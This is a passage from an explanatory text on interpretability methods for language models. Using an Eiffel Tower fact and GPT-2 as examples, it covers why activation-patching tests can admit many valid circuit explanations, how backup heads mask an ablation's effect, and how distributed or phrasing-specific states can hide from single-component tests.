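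| Related fact | Patches a question about the tower's height | The answer becomes "Berlin" |

The control with random weights matters. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of GPT-2's MLP layer with random numbers, they still found a direction there that affected the answer, and its effect was stronger than before.

The last two controls test what the direction represents. Copying the state between two differently worded prompts about the Eiffel Tower shouldn't change the answer. If it does, the state may contain something about the wording. In the height question, a state that represents the landmark, copied from a Brandenburg Gate prompt, should lead to the gate's height, whereas a state that only makes "Berlin" more likely might produce the city's name.

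### Several explanations that all pass

Even a test without these faults may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute XOR as "either input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

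Researchers found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit that treated every neuron as a logical step, such as "both inputs are 1", and fitted the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to parts of the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, and each algorithm had at least one such match.

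Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are much larger but also learn far more tasks, so we can't predict from these results how many explanations one fact would have. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

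A circuit that works by itself isn't necessarily the one the full network relies on. It may combine two mechanisms, as with addition and the box task. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should also have to justify leaving components out.

They also consider a more relaxed view, in which several explanations are acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network. This works for our question if the explanations all give the same account of what the phrasings share. A developer doesn't need to know which of 85 circuits is the right one if all of them send both Eiffel Tower prompts through the same neuron. If the explanations differ on what the phrasings share, the developer should look for an intervention for which they predict different results.

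### Shared states that a test misses

A test can miss a shared state when the model compensates for the intervention. A 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that some components in large language models are normally inactive but take over when researchers disable another component. GPT-2 small has backup heads of this kind for the Mary and John task.

Suppose the main attention head adds 5 points to the score for "Paris" on every Eiffel Tower prompt. A backup head adds nothing while the main head works, but adds 4 points when the main head is disabled. Disabling the main head then lowers the score by only 1 point, and disabling the backup alone changes nothing. Disabling both lowers the score by 5 points. The researcher could also measure the main head's full 5-point effect by disabling it while holding the backup's contribution at its normal value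 of zero.

Intervening on several components at once also helps if a model stores several complete copies of a fact. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty candidate components form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so researchers usually need other evidence about which ones to test together.

Information can also be spread so widely that no single component seems to carry it. Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in the attention heads of one GPT-2 layer. Every head alone had an IIA of 0%, and the two most important heads together had less than 20%, but the layer's combined attention output had about 48%, and the residual stream after it about 70%. Someone who tested one head at a time would have concluded that the information wasn't there. Wu and colleagues found it by testing all the heads together and then leaving out one at a time.

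A component can also have several functions. Disabling it then changes unrelated answers too, so the effect is less specific even if every Eiffel Tower answer depends on that component. Patching a direction within the layer, as DAS does, may separate the functions. Researchers are then less likely to miss a shared state, but they again risk finding a direction that the model doesn't use.

Finally, an average score can hide a state that only some phrasings share. The network described earlier has one list of landmarks for descriptive sentences and another for travel advice. If a swap works only when the base and source prompts use the same list, then with five phrasings of each type for both landmarks, 50 of the 100 possible pairs succeed. Swaps always work within a type and never across types, but the resulting IIA of 50% could be mistaken for a sign of a weak or noisy common factor.

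*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) checks which pairs of inputs can swap states successfully, then looks for groups in which the algorithm fits. A group chosen because its swaps worked will look consistent partly by chance, so researchers need to test it on new prompts. Rai and colleagues likewise treat the groups in their circuit experiments as hypotheses to test and don't assume that each has its own mechanism.
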